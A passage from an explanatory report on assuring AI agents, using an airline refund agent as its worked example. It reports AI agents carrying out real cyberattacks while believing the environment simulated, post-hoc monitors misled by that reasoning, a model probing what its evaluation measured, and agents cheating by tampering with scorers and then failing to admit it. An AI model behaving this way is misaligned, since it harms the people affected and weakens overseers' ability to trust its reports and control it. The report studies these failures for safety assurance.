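A clerk would have to stop at least 99% of wrong refunds to justify C1, and at least 90% to justify C2. In the invented trial from the section on autonomy cases, the clerk caught 7 of every 16 errors (about 44%), which justifies only C3, the same class as for an agent that nobody watches.

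Real figures for programming agents are worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment and approved the agent's commands. Once per session, the experimenters replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as the sessions went on. Even the classifier narrowly misses the automotive threshold for C2.

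Combining the two checks would have helped very little, because the testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have stopped about 16. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, just as one cause can disable both valves.

Anthropic published the experiment to support making the classifier its default, and the testers had no project of their own to lose. A clerk who answers for the airline's money might look more carefully, but the decline over a session looks like ordinary fatigue, which would affect clerks too. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) found a similar weakness in a laboratory flight simulation. People with a usually reliable automated aid missed events it did not flag, and some followed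 its wrong advice even though valid instruments contradicted it. This tendency to trust a machine over one's own checks is called automation bias. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which grades that case on the same three automotive factors, lists automation bias among its reasons for not assuming that human oversight gives high controllability.

Some users also remove the control. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions in Claude Code started in a mode that skips permission prompts. An assurance case for the default settings would be wrong about those sessions. The airline should therefore make sure its clerks can't switch off the approval step.

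The form of the request may also matter. Users of Claude Code approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them. Neither figure measures accuracy, because most prompts are harmless and people may reject a plan over taste. Still, people apparently think harder about one decision on a whole plan than about each of many small ones. The clerks might do better reviewing each case once, with the fare rule and the calculation, than approving every step.

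Anthropic's usage study recommends against rules that require approval of every action, because they create friction without necessarily improving safety. It argues that people should instead be able to monitor the agent and intervene. The study also found human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where approving every step is less practical. The argument is convincing for programming, where people can test and review the code before they release it, but weaker for refunds, because a clerk who notices a wrong payment in the log is too late to stop it.

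Approval therefore deserves credit to the extent that the airline can show it works, as with the drone's parachute. The airline could borrow a method from airport security, where software shows screeners X-ray images of fictional weapons among those of real bags. It could plant wrong refunds among the real ones and count how many the clerks refuse, including at the end of a long shift. Until it has done so, C3 is the safer assumption.

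### Objections to integrity levels

Integrity levels mostly grade the development process, and a good process doesn't prove a low failure rate. The developer of SIL 3 software may have shown only that the team used the prescribed methods, though a buyer might conclude from the SIL table that the software fails dangerously less than once in ten million hours. DO-178C warns that a software level does not imply a failure rate, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge long-standing reservations about SILs. Testing can rarely demonstrate very low failure rates, so a level is better evidence of effort than of reliability. A team can still use levels to avoid spending as much effort on small refunds as on medical certificates.

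Exposure can also be hard to estimate. The airline knows how many refunds it pays, but the developer of a general-purpose agent often doesn't know what people use it for. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades in its sample of tool calls were real, and suspected that many of the riskiest actions were tests. The scale is also easy to manipulate. If an analyst divides "refunds" into refunds for each route and weekday, every entry becomes rare and gets a lower level, although the agent and the total loss are the same.

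The most serious objection to using ASILs for agents is that ISO 26262 covers only hazards from malfunctions, in which a system doesn't do what its designers intended. Another standard, ISO 21448, covers functions that work as designed but are inadequate, such as a camera that has no fault but can't recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothing. Most of the refund agent's mistakes are of this second kind. When it misreads a passenger's message, no part has broken and there is no programming error to find and correct. Users of ISO 21448 search for the conditions that trigger such failures and test whether the remaining risk meets a criterion set in advance, rather than assigning ASILs. A car maker needs both standards, and an airline that borrowed only the ASIL grid would have a level for the gateway's faults but not for the model's poor judgement.

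Researchers have started to extend the methods to cover this. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) identify additions to conventional assurance in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, but they expect even a combination of these to only partly close the gaps.

### Levels proposed for agents and frontier models

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) proposes the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework. An organisation lists the risks that come with an agent's components, design and capabilities, and scores each from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. Risks that reach the organisation's thresholds on both scales need explicit controls. These come in three tiers: cardinal controls, which are mandatory; standard controls, which the organisation should adopt or adapt; and best-practice controls, which are for high-risk systems.

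In one example, a research agent has 38 possible risks. With thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, 10 remain, and these require 17 controls. A programming agent has 48 possible risks, and 25 remain, partly because its owner is more cautious and sets the likelihood threshold at 3. The method is simple enough for a team with no safety engineers. But since a risk must reach both thresholds, the owner of the research agent could set aside a catastrophic risk with a likelihood of 2. The automotive grid, by contrast, still gives an A to a fatal hazard in a very rare situation if nobody can control it. An integrity level is also mainly meant to set how well a team must show that each control works, while these tiers mostly determine which controls to adopt.

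Feakins and colleagues suggest that AI companies develop an equivalent of SILs and ASILs for frontier models. They see a partial precedent in Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, which call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a dangerous capability. But companies set these levels themselves, whereas an industry standard usually defines a SIL. Feakins and colleagues would like common standards for the separate hazards within each level, so that outsiders could see what a developer had to do.

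They also point out that if risk is probability multiplied by severity, no amount of evidence would be enough for a model with even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, because the severity is effectively infinite. They suggest the British principle that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, which lets a developer stop when reducing the risk further would take effort and expense grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The airline doesn't face this problem with refunds, because it can set a maximum loss and program the gateway to enforce it.

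## Operational design domains for software agents

The airline's cap on losses holds only under the conditions assumed in its argument, which are direct bookings, a working gateway and at most 2,000 cases a week. Car makers call such a set of conditions an operational design domain (ODD). They also plan how a vehicle will detect that it is leaving its domain and what it will do next.

### The domain in vehicle standards

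*J3016* (2021), the engineering association SAE International's guide to driving automation terms, defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the conditions in which a particular driving system is designed to operate. One of its examples is a truck that collects parts at a fenced-off sea port and delivers them to a distribution centre 30 miles away, always by the same route and only in daylight. Such limits usually reflect what the technology can do, though a maker may also set them for commercial reasons.

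The British Standards Institution published a list of attributes for describing an ODD, PAS 1883, in August 2020. ISO (2023) followed with ISO 34503, which sorts the attributes under three headings:

- Scenery covers things that stay in place, such as types of road, lane markings, junctions and traffic lights.
- Environmental conditions include rain, wind, light and the vehicle's data connection.
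- Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

An operational design domain can include a condition, exclude it, or allow it only in combination with another, such as driving in rain below a certain speed. The boundary has to be objective, which rules out a phrase like "good weather".

ISO also separates the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the real conditions where someone wants to use the vehicle. A city may have fog even if the maker designed the car for clear days. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything that can happen in the target domain, so it expects the vehicle to have a fallback for when it leaves the ODD.

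### A level needs a domain

SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. This scale is different from Feng and colleagues' L1 to L5 for agents. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when the system signals. At Level 4 the system handles its own failures, but only inside its ODD. A Level 5 system has no such restriction and can drive wherever a typically skilled person reasonably could.

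Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades because barriers keep everything else off their track. A Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather needs much more capable technology, even though its level is lower. SAE International therefore holds that an accurate description of a driving feature includes both its level and its operational design domain (ODD), except at Levels 0 and 5.

An agent's autonomy level also tells us little about its risk unless we know its environment. Feng and colleagues argue that a developer can choose the level independently of the environment, which seems right as a point about design. But an L5 refund agent connected to a practice copy of the gateway can't lose any money, while the same agent on the live gateway could make a wrong payment every few minutes.

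The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, states that no third party can determine a vehicle's complete operational design domain (ODD) by testing it, so the manufacturer has to describe it. Similarly, under SAE International's approach, manufacturers assign driving automation levels as a statement of design intent, because no set of tests could conclusively verify them. Someone certifying a software agent also depends on the developer to declare its domain, but can then find cases where the agent fails inside it.

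### How a vehicle notices that it is leaving

SACE, the York guidance on autonomous systems, requires a developer to show that a system recognises the boundary of its domain. Hawkins and colleagues accept, however, that no system will do this perfectly.

A vehicle often can't measure an ODD limit directly and has to use a proxy. In one example, a car's ODD sets a maximum intensity of rain, but the car has only the sensor that controls its windscreen wipers. It treats the switch to fast wiping as the boundary, which is acceptable because the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the limit. Sensors are also noisy and slow, so designers leave a margin. A drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h might stop at 12 km/h.

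A vehicle near the boundary of its domain may also switch in and out of autonomous operation repeatedly. Hawkins and colleagues describe a ship that steers itself only in wide channels and keeps handing control to its crew as the seaway narrows and widens. One remedy is to treat the vehicle as outside its domain for a minimum time after each exit. However, a brief lapse in a required condition does not always count as an exit. SAE International gives the example of a car that needs visible lane lines but can manage a short stretch without them by following the vehicle ahead.

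When a vehicle hands control to a person, that person needs time to understand the situation. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that a driver can need around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over. People who rarely take over also lose practice, and the vehicle tends to hand over control when conditions are difficult.

### Stopping safely

When a trip can't or shouldn't continue, the aim is to reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A typical Level 4 vehicle would pull onto the shoulder, turn on its hazard lights and call for help. At Level 3, the person has to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition.

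SAE International lets the minimal risk condition vary with the type of failure, and may accept a stop in the vehicle's own lane. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a proposal to tighten this definition. If a minimal risk condition is whatever state the system can still reach, every system always reaches it, and any car that can stop would qualify for Level 4. The proposal therefore distinguishes the "attainable" condition from the "expected" one, which is what a working driving system could achieve given the road and the rest of the vehicle.

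For example, a car with a broken driveshaft may have to stop in a traffic lane because nothing could move it to the shoulder. The attainable and expected conditions are then the same. But if a collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors, a working system could still have reached the shoulder. Stopping in the lane may then be the best option left, but it is still a failure of the driving system.

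### Five dimensions for an agent

Researchers have started to apply the operational design domain (ODD) to AI in general. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes using ODDs because most audits of algorithms examine a system's general properties without considering where it operates. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) defines an agent's ODD by factors that include its use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and consequences of failure, and lists 52 candidate use cases in finance.

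Bensalem, Dong and colleagues give the most detailed version in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, a position paper from May 2026. Their ODD has five dimensions:

- physical: geometry, obstacles and movement
- perceptual: which sensors work and how far they can see
- contextual: the time of day, how crowded a place is and who has access
- governance: who has authorised the action, and which policies apply where
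- social: restricted roles, privacy and similar norms

The first three come from vehicle standards. Bensalem and colleagues added the other two because an agent works inside an institution. For example, a robot may be able to get through a crowded hospital corridor at an hour when the hospital forbids it.

Before and during a task, a monitor estimates the state of the world, and a separate check decides whether that state is inside the ODD. The same estimate always gives the same answer, which makes the decision easy to audit. If the state is inside the ODD, the system also sets an autonomy envelope, E(ŵ) = (L, Π, H), where ŵ is the estimated state, L the autonomy level, Π the set of permitted actions and tools, and H the longest run before a checkpoint. As conditions get worse, the system may only tighten the envelope, hand over to a person or move to a minimal risk condition.

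In an example from Bensalem and colleagues, a care-home robot has to visit three rooms. A clinical procedure is under way in Room 15, so the system blocks that visit and notifies the caregiver. The corridor to Room 12 is badly lit but still inside the domain, and the robot may use it only below a set speed. Bensalem and colleagues also derive probability bounds for the whole architecture, but they report no experiment with a working agent.

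### A domain and two envelopes for the refund agent

A refund desk has no obstacles, so the nearest thing to the physical dimension is the software that the agent runs on. With invented figures, the airline's ODD might look like this:

| Dimension | Condition | How software outside the model could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | The tested versions of the model, instructions and tools are running, and the gateway confirms payments within a minute | Compare version numbers and time the gateway's replies |
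| Perceptual | The agent can read the whole booking, and the fare rules are less than a day old | Look for empty fields and read the date of the last update |
| Contextual | The passenger booked directly and paid by card in euros, and at most 300 refunds are waiting for a clerk | Read the booking record and count the queue |
| Governance | The airline has authorised agent refunds in the country of sale, and a clerk is on duty | Read the list of authorised countries and the staff logins |
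| Social | The case does not involve illness, bereavement or a child travelling alone | Partly from the booking; otherwise somebody has to understand the message |

Inside this domain, the agent works in one of two envelopes:

| | Small refunds | Everything else in the domain |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The refund is at most 50 euros, the week's count is below 2,000 cases, and the gateway confirms within five seconds | Any of those three conditions fails |
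| Level | L5 | L4 |
| Permitted actions | Read bookings and fare rules, cancel the ticket, pay once per booking | The same, but the gateway waits for a clerk's approval before it pays |
| Longest run before a checkpoint | 20 payments, which a clerk then reviews | One payment |

The limit of 20 payments comes from the airline's tolerance of 1,000 euros in wrong payments a week. Even if the agent got every payment wrong, it could lose only 20 × 50 = 1,000 euros before a clerk checked. But 2,000 cases a week could then require 100 checkpoints. A limit of 200 payments would reduce that to at most ten, but raise the possible loss before each checkpoint to 10,000 euros.

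A storm shows how the domain and the envelopes work together. Once the count reaches 2,000, the agent drops from L5 to L4 and the clerks' queue starts to grow. When more than 300 refunds are waiting, the agent leaves its domain. It still records claims but handles no more payments. This protects the airline's money, but passengers may wait past the legal deadline, which is another hazard on the list. To stop the agent from repeatedly leaving and re-entering the domain, the airline could keep it out until the queue falls to 100.

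The software has to repeat these checks at every step. Tuan and Sanyal count an agent's run as compliant only if every action is permitted, within the approved subject area, and consistent with the safety properties and regulations. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying agents, extends the decision to the combined effect of actions, including their order, total exposure and what happens when several run at once. It also requires an accountable decision to accept the residual risk, so technical evidence for an envelope does not by itself authorise its use.

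### When a payment is half done

Suppose the agent has cancelled a passenger's ticket and sent the payment gateway a refund command, but the language model goes offline before the gateway confirms the refund. If the software stops there, the passenger may have neither a seat nor her money, and the airline's staff may not know. If it resends the command, it may refund her twice.

A suitable minimal risk condition would have four parts:

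1. The gateway refuses any further payment on the booking.
2. A small program uses the payment's reference number to ask the gateway whether the money has gone out.
3. A clerk receives the case, with a record of the completed steps and the legal deadline.
4. The passenger receives a standard message saying that a clerk will finish her refund.

This is stable because the airline can't pay twice and the case can't disappear. Some risk remains because the passenger has to wait for the clerk.

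None of the four parts uses the language model, because the model may be what has failed. SAE International gives a similar example, in which a vehicle's main electrical power fails and the driving system uses a backup source to reach a minimal risk condition. Under the Stanford proposal's standard, an airline without such a backup could not excuse an abandoned case by saying the agent had done its best. But if the gateway is offline, no program can find out whether the money has gone. The expected minimal risk condition is then to hold the case and check again later, much as the car with the broken driveshaft may stop where it is.

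### Text has no agreed measure of distance

The drone's safety margin works because wind speed is a number. Nobody has a comparable number for how far a passenger's message is from the messages the airline tested. "You cancelled my flight" and "I cancelled my flight" differ by one word but may fall under different fare rules, while "the plane never left and I want my money" may need the same treatment as "You cancelled my flight". Web pages pose the same problem, and their owners can rewrite them overnight.

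Bensalem and colleagues would like a guarantee to weaken gradually as conditions move away from those tested, instead of holding fully up to the boundary and then not at all. That requires a measure of distance between behaviours, and they know of none for the meanings that language models handle. Existing detectors can flag inputs unlike a model's training data, but they don't determine whether an input is within the agent's domain. The refund agent's model has probably seen thousands of messages about group bookings in training, even though group bookings are outside the agent's domain.

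*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests that testers declare a bounded space, sample it systematically, and claim coverage of only that space. The airline could do this for anything it can list. For example, six fare types, ten countries and three reasons for a refund give 180 combinations, and a team could test them all. But the airline can't list every way passengers might describe their problems, so it should define its domain as far as possible by fields in the booking record and accept that the agent will still meet unfamiliar wording within that domain.

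### When the agent judges its own domain

ISO 34503 does not cover how a vehicle should monitor the attributes of its ODD. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* gives this task to the agent, which should recognise when a request is outside its assessed domain and then halt, refuse or escalate. This is practical because the model is often the only component that can interpret the request, but an agent that misinterprets a request may also misjudge whether that request is within its domain.

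A yes-or-no check doesn't remove this problem if the model supplies the estimate behind it. It will give the same wrong answer every time it receives the same wrong estimate. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a graded alternative, in which the agent may take an action a only if

Pr(a meets all the conditions) ≥ α(R(a))

where R(a) is how serious the action is and α is a threshold that never falls as R(a) rises. The airline might demand 95% confidence for a refund of 20 euros and 99.9% for one of 2,000. The rule is sensible if the probabilities are accurate. They are hardest to check in unfamiliar cases, where the airline would need them most.

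Failures in cybersecurity tests show what can happen when an agent is wrong about its domain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers the three break-ins mentioned in the section on autonomy cases and a fourth that Anthropic found later. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environment had been isolated as intended.

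In ODD terms, the assumption about the domain was false from the start. The models never crossed a boundary, so a monitor that watched for a change in conditions would have had nothing to detect. The instructions also did not state which systems were in scope, which is part of the governance dimension.

The three models that Anthropic studied in depth went wrong in different ways:

- An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It later recognised the mistake and stopped, but when Anthropic reran the episode, the model carried on in most runs.
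- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.
- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence against this. Anthropic showed the same evidence to separate copies of the model without the preceding context, and they were much more likely to read it as coming from a real system.

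Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence better when it was not in the middle of the task, which is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on an agent to judge its own domain. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. Anthropic now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs.

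A model that monitors an agent can repeat the agent's error. Anthropic tested new monitors that read an agent's reasoning after it has acted, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

This fault is also hard to test for. In a simulated reconstruction, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models took such an action only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower rate implies for real systems. ISO 34503 treats scenarios outside the ODD as an important part of vehicle testing, but Anthropic's earlier tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about whether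 the environment was real.

The airline could make a similar mistake by telling its agent that it is working on the practice gateway when a wrong setting has connected it to the live one. The agent might then pay out real money during what it treats as a drill. More careful instructions would not help much. The airline should give the test agent a password that works only on the practice gateway, and have a program confirm before each test that the live gateway rejects that password.

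### Dividing the domain into very small ones

The refund agent's ODD excludes group bookings, payments in other currencies and anyone who mentions an illness. Each exclusion makes the assurance case easier to argue but sends more work back to the clerks. Exclusions reduce the usefulness of a general-purpose agent even more, because people buy it to take on tasks that nobody specified in advance. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that engineers can anticipate the hazards of a system with a specific function, while those of a general-purpose system depend on everything people might ask of it and everywhere they might use it.

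As a partial remedy for vehicles, they suggest dividing the domain into very small ones, called micro-ODDs, each with its own assured guard. A single backup guard for all conditions tends to intervene too often and too crudely, for instance with emergency braking. In traffic, the guard might use forward-looking radar and emergency braking. On a highway, it might use longer-range cameras and adjust the speed. A detector identifies the current micro-ODD and selects the guard.

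For refunds, one micro-ODD might cover only flights that the airline cancelled, for a single passenger who paid the full fare by card. The guard looks up the flight in the operations database and allows exactly one payment, equal to the fare. Another might cover flexible tickets that the passenger cancelled before departure, with a guard that calculates the fee. The airline can add micro-ODDs one at a time as it gathers evidence and send every other case to a clerk. The agent can then handle more kinds of refund without anyone having to assure the model for refunds in general.

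The detector becomes critical, because if it chooses wrongly, the wrong guard applies. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that engineers assure the detector too, but they think its task is fairly simple and might not need AI. That is plausible for the refunds above, where the booking record contains all the necessary facts, but less so when the right category depends on what the passenger means.

A case can also move out of a small domain while the agent is handling it. If the airline cancels a flight while the agent is processing the passenger's own cancellation, she is owed the full fare instead of the fare minus a fee, so the detector has to check the case again just before payment. The loss limits of separate domains also add up, so ten micro-ODDs with limits of 1,000 euros a week each allow a total loss of 10,000 euros a week.

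The approach probably works best where a business already sorts its cases into types. An agent that browses the open web or runs commands on a computer has no such types. Its developer could still pick out a few common tasks, such as reading files in one folder, and assure those. For anything else, the agent would have to ask a person.

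## How much testing can show about rare failures

Even with a guard on every small domain, the airline needs to know how often the agent itself makes errors. It can run the agent on many test cases and count them. If it finds none, a simple formula gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the result.

### The rule of three

Suppose each case has the same chance p of failure and the cases are independent. The chance that n cases all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

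(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases. If the true rate were above the bound, the test would have had less than a 5% chance of coming out clean, which is not the same as a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound.

If the airline has no other evidence, the log of 500 test refunds in the refund argument therefore gives a bound of 0.6% for the gateway. About 300 cases without an error are enough to support the claim that the agent makes a wrong payment in at most 1 case in 100. But an agent with a true error rate of 1 in 200, half the limit, would pass that test only 22% of the time. A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a test that allows one error needs about 470 cases. The airline must fix the number of cases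 in advance, because the bound no longer holds if it keeps testing until the record looks good.

Rarer failures take many more test cases to rule out. Suppose the airline wants to show that at most 1 case in 10,000 sends one passenger's details to another. That takes 30,000 cases, or 15 weeks at 2,000 cases a week, and somebody has to read every message. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean about ten leaks a year. Showing that the rate is at most 1 in a million would take 3 million cases, or nearly 29 years.

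### Aircraft and cars

Aircraft makers ran into the limits of testing long before software agents existed. A catastrophic failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that testing for a billion hours would take around 115,000 years with one system and more than a century with a thousand copies running continuously.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concludes that no statistical method avoids the problem. It finds that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures engineers observe as they repair a program, also need far too much testing. The paper also considers running several separately written versions of a program, but the benefit depends on the versions failing independently, and experiments can't establish that at such low failure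 rates.

If a system has run for n hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about one half (Littlewood and Strigini, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-based Systems*, 1993).

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how much driving it would take to measure the safety of self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse. A fleet of a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

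All of these figures assume that the tests are valid, which is hard to achieve. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, testers must draw cases at random from the real mix of use, reproduce the real environment, judge every outcome correctly, and have reason to think that the future will resemble the past. The certification company DNV adds in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that random sampling spends most of the budget on uneventful scenarios, because failures tend to come from unusual combinations of conditions. Testers can find more failures by seeking out those combinations, but they then have to estimate how often each combination arises in use.

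### What prior evidence buys

Regulators approve aircraft anyway, because engineers also examine how a team designed and built the software. Suppose this examination leaves them 95% confident that a system contains no faults. Conservative Bayesian inference combines that confidence with the test record, using worst-case assumptions about whatever the engineers don't know. Bloomfield and Rushby report that after n hours without failure, one can expect about another 10n hours without failure, whereas testing alone gave an even chance of another n.

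Most of the extra confidence comes from the engineers' judgement rather than from the test. They were 95% sure that the system had no fault, so even without testing, the chance of a failure in the next 10n hours would have been at most 5%. Testing reduces that maximum to about 3.6%. The worst case is a fault with a failure rate low enough to survive the test but high enough to cause trouble soon afterwards. If the engineers' judgement is too optimistic, a feasible amount of testing may not reveal this.

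Bloomfield and Rushby describe another way to reduce testing, called bootstrapping. An aircraft type may need to be safe for a billion hours over its life, but the first few aircraft might fly only 100,000 hours in their first year. With the tenfold multiplier, 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to justify that year's flying, and the year's experience would then help justify the next. Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, objects that early users bear more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider this acceptable as long as the risk is tolerable from the start. The method also assumes no failures in service and no change that would make past experience irrelevant.

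The airline could use this reasoning for its gateway, whose code an engineer can read, but not in this form for the language model. Nobody can start from 95% confidence that the model has no faults when everyone knows it sometimes misreads messages. Good results from an earlier version are weaker prior evidence, and the airline would have to argue that they carry over to the new version.

### Why agents are harder to test

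An agent's steps are not independent trials. Suppose the refund agent makes 20 tool calls in each of 1,500 test cases, or 30,000 calls in total. If it misreads the ticket at the second call in a case, the mistake carries over to the remaining 18, so the airline has at most 1,500 independent trials.

Even whole test cases may provide less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose a team writes 30,000 test messages by rewording 180 combinations of fare type, country and reason. If the agent's errors depend on the fare rule rather than the wording, the evidence is closer to that from 180 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.7% instead of 0.01%. Bensalem and colleagues, who proposed the autonomy envelope, review statistical methods that tolerate some dependence between steps, but find none that yet handles runs that vary in length and pass through several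 kinds of safeguard.

Conditions in use also differ from those in testing, partly because users change their behavior as they learn how the agent responds. Once passengers discover a wording that reliably produces refunds, they will send it far more often than it appeared in any test sample.

The model may also change. If the supplier updates it in the tenth week of a 15-week test, the count starts again. Bensalem and colleagues accept that this applies to their own architecture. The structure of their argument still holds for a new model, but someone must re-estimate every probability in it.

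The hardest problem is that a model may recognise a test. Forkast, a news site, reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The model tried to work out what the evaluation was measuring and was completely wrong in about 70% of samples. This is thin evidence, and a wrong guess may do no harm, but it shows a model adapting its behaviour to its guess about the test. The rule of three bounds the failure rate in tests, so if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, no number of clean trials will bound its failure rate in use.

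Real cases help with several of these problems. While clerks still approve every payment, the airline can record what the agent proposes for actual passengers and compare it with the fare rules. This record reflects the real mix of cases, and the agent should be less likely to treat them as a test. The agent may still behave differently once clerks no longer approve its payments.

### Measuring reliability instead of average success

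Most benchmarks report how often an agent succeeds, usually from one run of each task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that this hides what safety engineers most want to know. Their study first appeared in February 2026, and a later version covers 15 models. It defines twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | What the measures compare or count |
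|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task give the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy falls when tools fail, data formats change, or somebody rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
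| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

Outcome consistency, for example, is the average over all tasks of (2s − 1)², where s is the share of a task's runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. An agent that misreads the same fare rule every time therefore counts as perfectly consistent. Such an error is easier to find in testing but does far more harm if nobody finds it.

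The overall reliability score averages the first three groups and leaves out safety. Rabanser and colleagues explain that an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%.

They ran the models on GAIA, a set of 165 general assistant tasks, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service tasks such as refunds and booking changes. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so they used only the other 26. Each model attempted each task five times under the same conditions. In further runs, they reworded instructions, changed data formats, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

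Reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had solved in another run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many were sensitive to rewording, which matters at a refund desk because passengers word their requests differently.

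Newer models estimated their overall chance of success more accurately, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which tasks they had got wrong. An airline that wants to send doubtful cases to a clerk needs the agent to identify them.

Recent models also broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. With so few tasks, the true rate of serious violations is uncertain. If an agent committed none in five runs of each of 26 tasks, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 2.3% for 130 independent runs. Since the runs repeat the same tasks, a bound based on 26 trials, about 11%, may be more accurate. The study used one agent design per benchmark and a language model to judge violations, and its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. The airline can use the study's measures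 to see which agent is steadier, but not to establish that a serious failure is very unlikely.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents with more autonomy. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful if somebody checks its work but unacceptable if nobody does.

### How often agents cheat

An agent may fail by meeting the literal terms of a goal in a way its user would forbid. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary.

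OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Each figure is an average over the scenarios, so a rate of 0.8% could come from an agent that cheats in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. If an airline's work resembled that one scenario, the average would greatly understate how often the agent would cheat there.

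A cheating rate also depends on the test. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports results from the UK AI Security Institute, which ran cybersecurity tasks 475 times per model. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study of 22 models on similar tasks, reports that strict instructions with explicit penalties reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under stricter instructions. The airline therefore can't use a published rate in its assurance case and has to measure its own agent, with its own instructions and tools.

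Asking the agent is not a reliable way to do this. The AI Security Institute found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and that they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood the rules.

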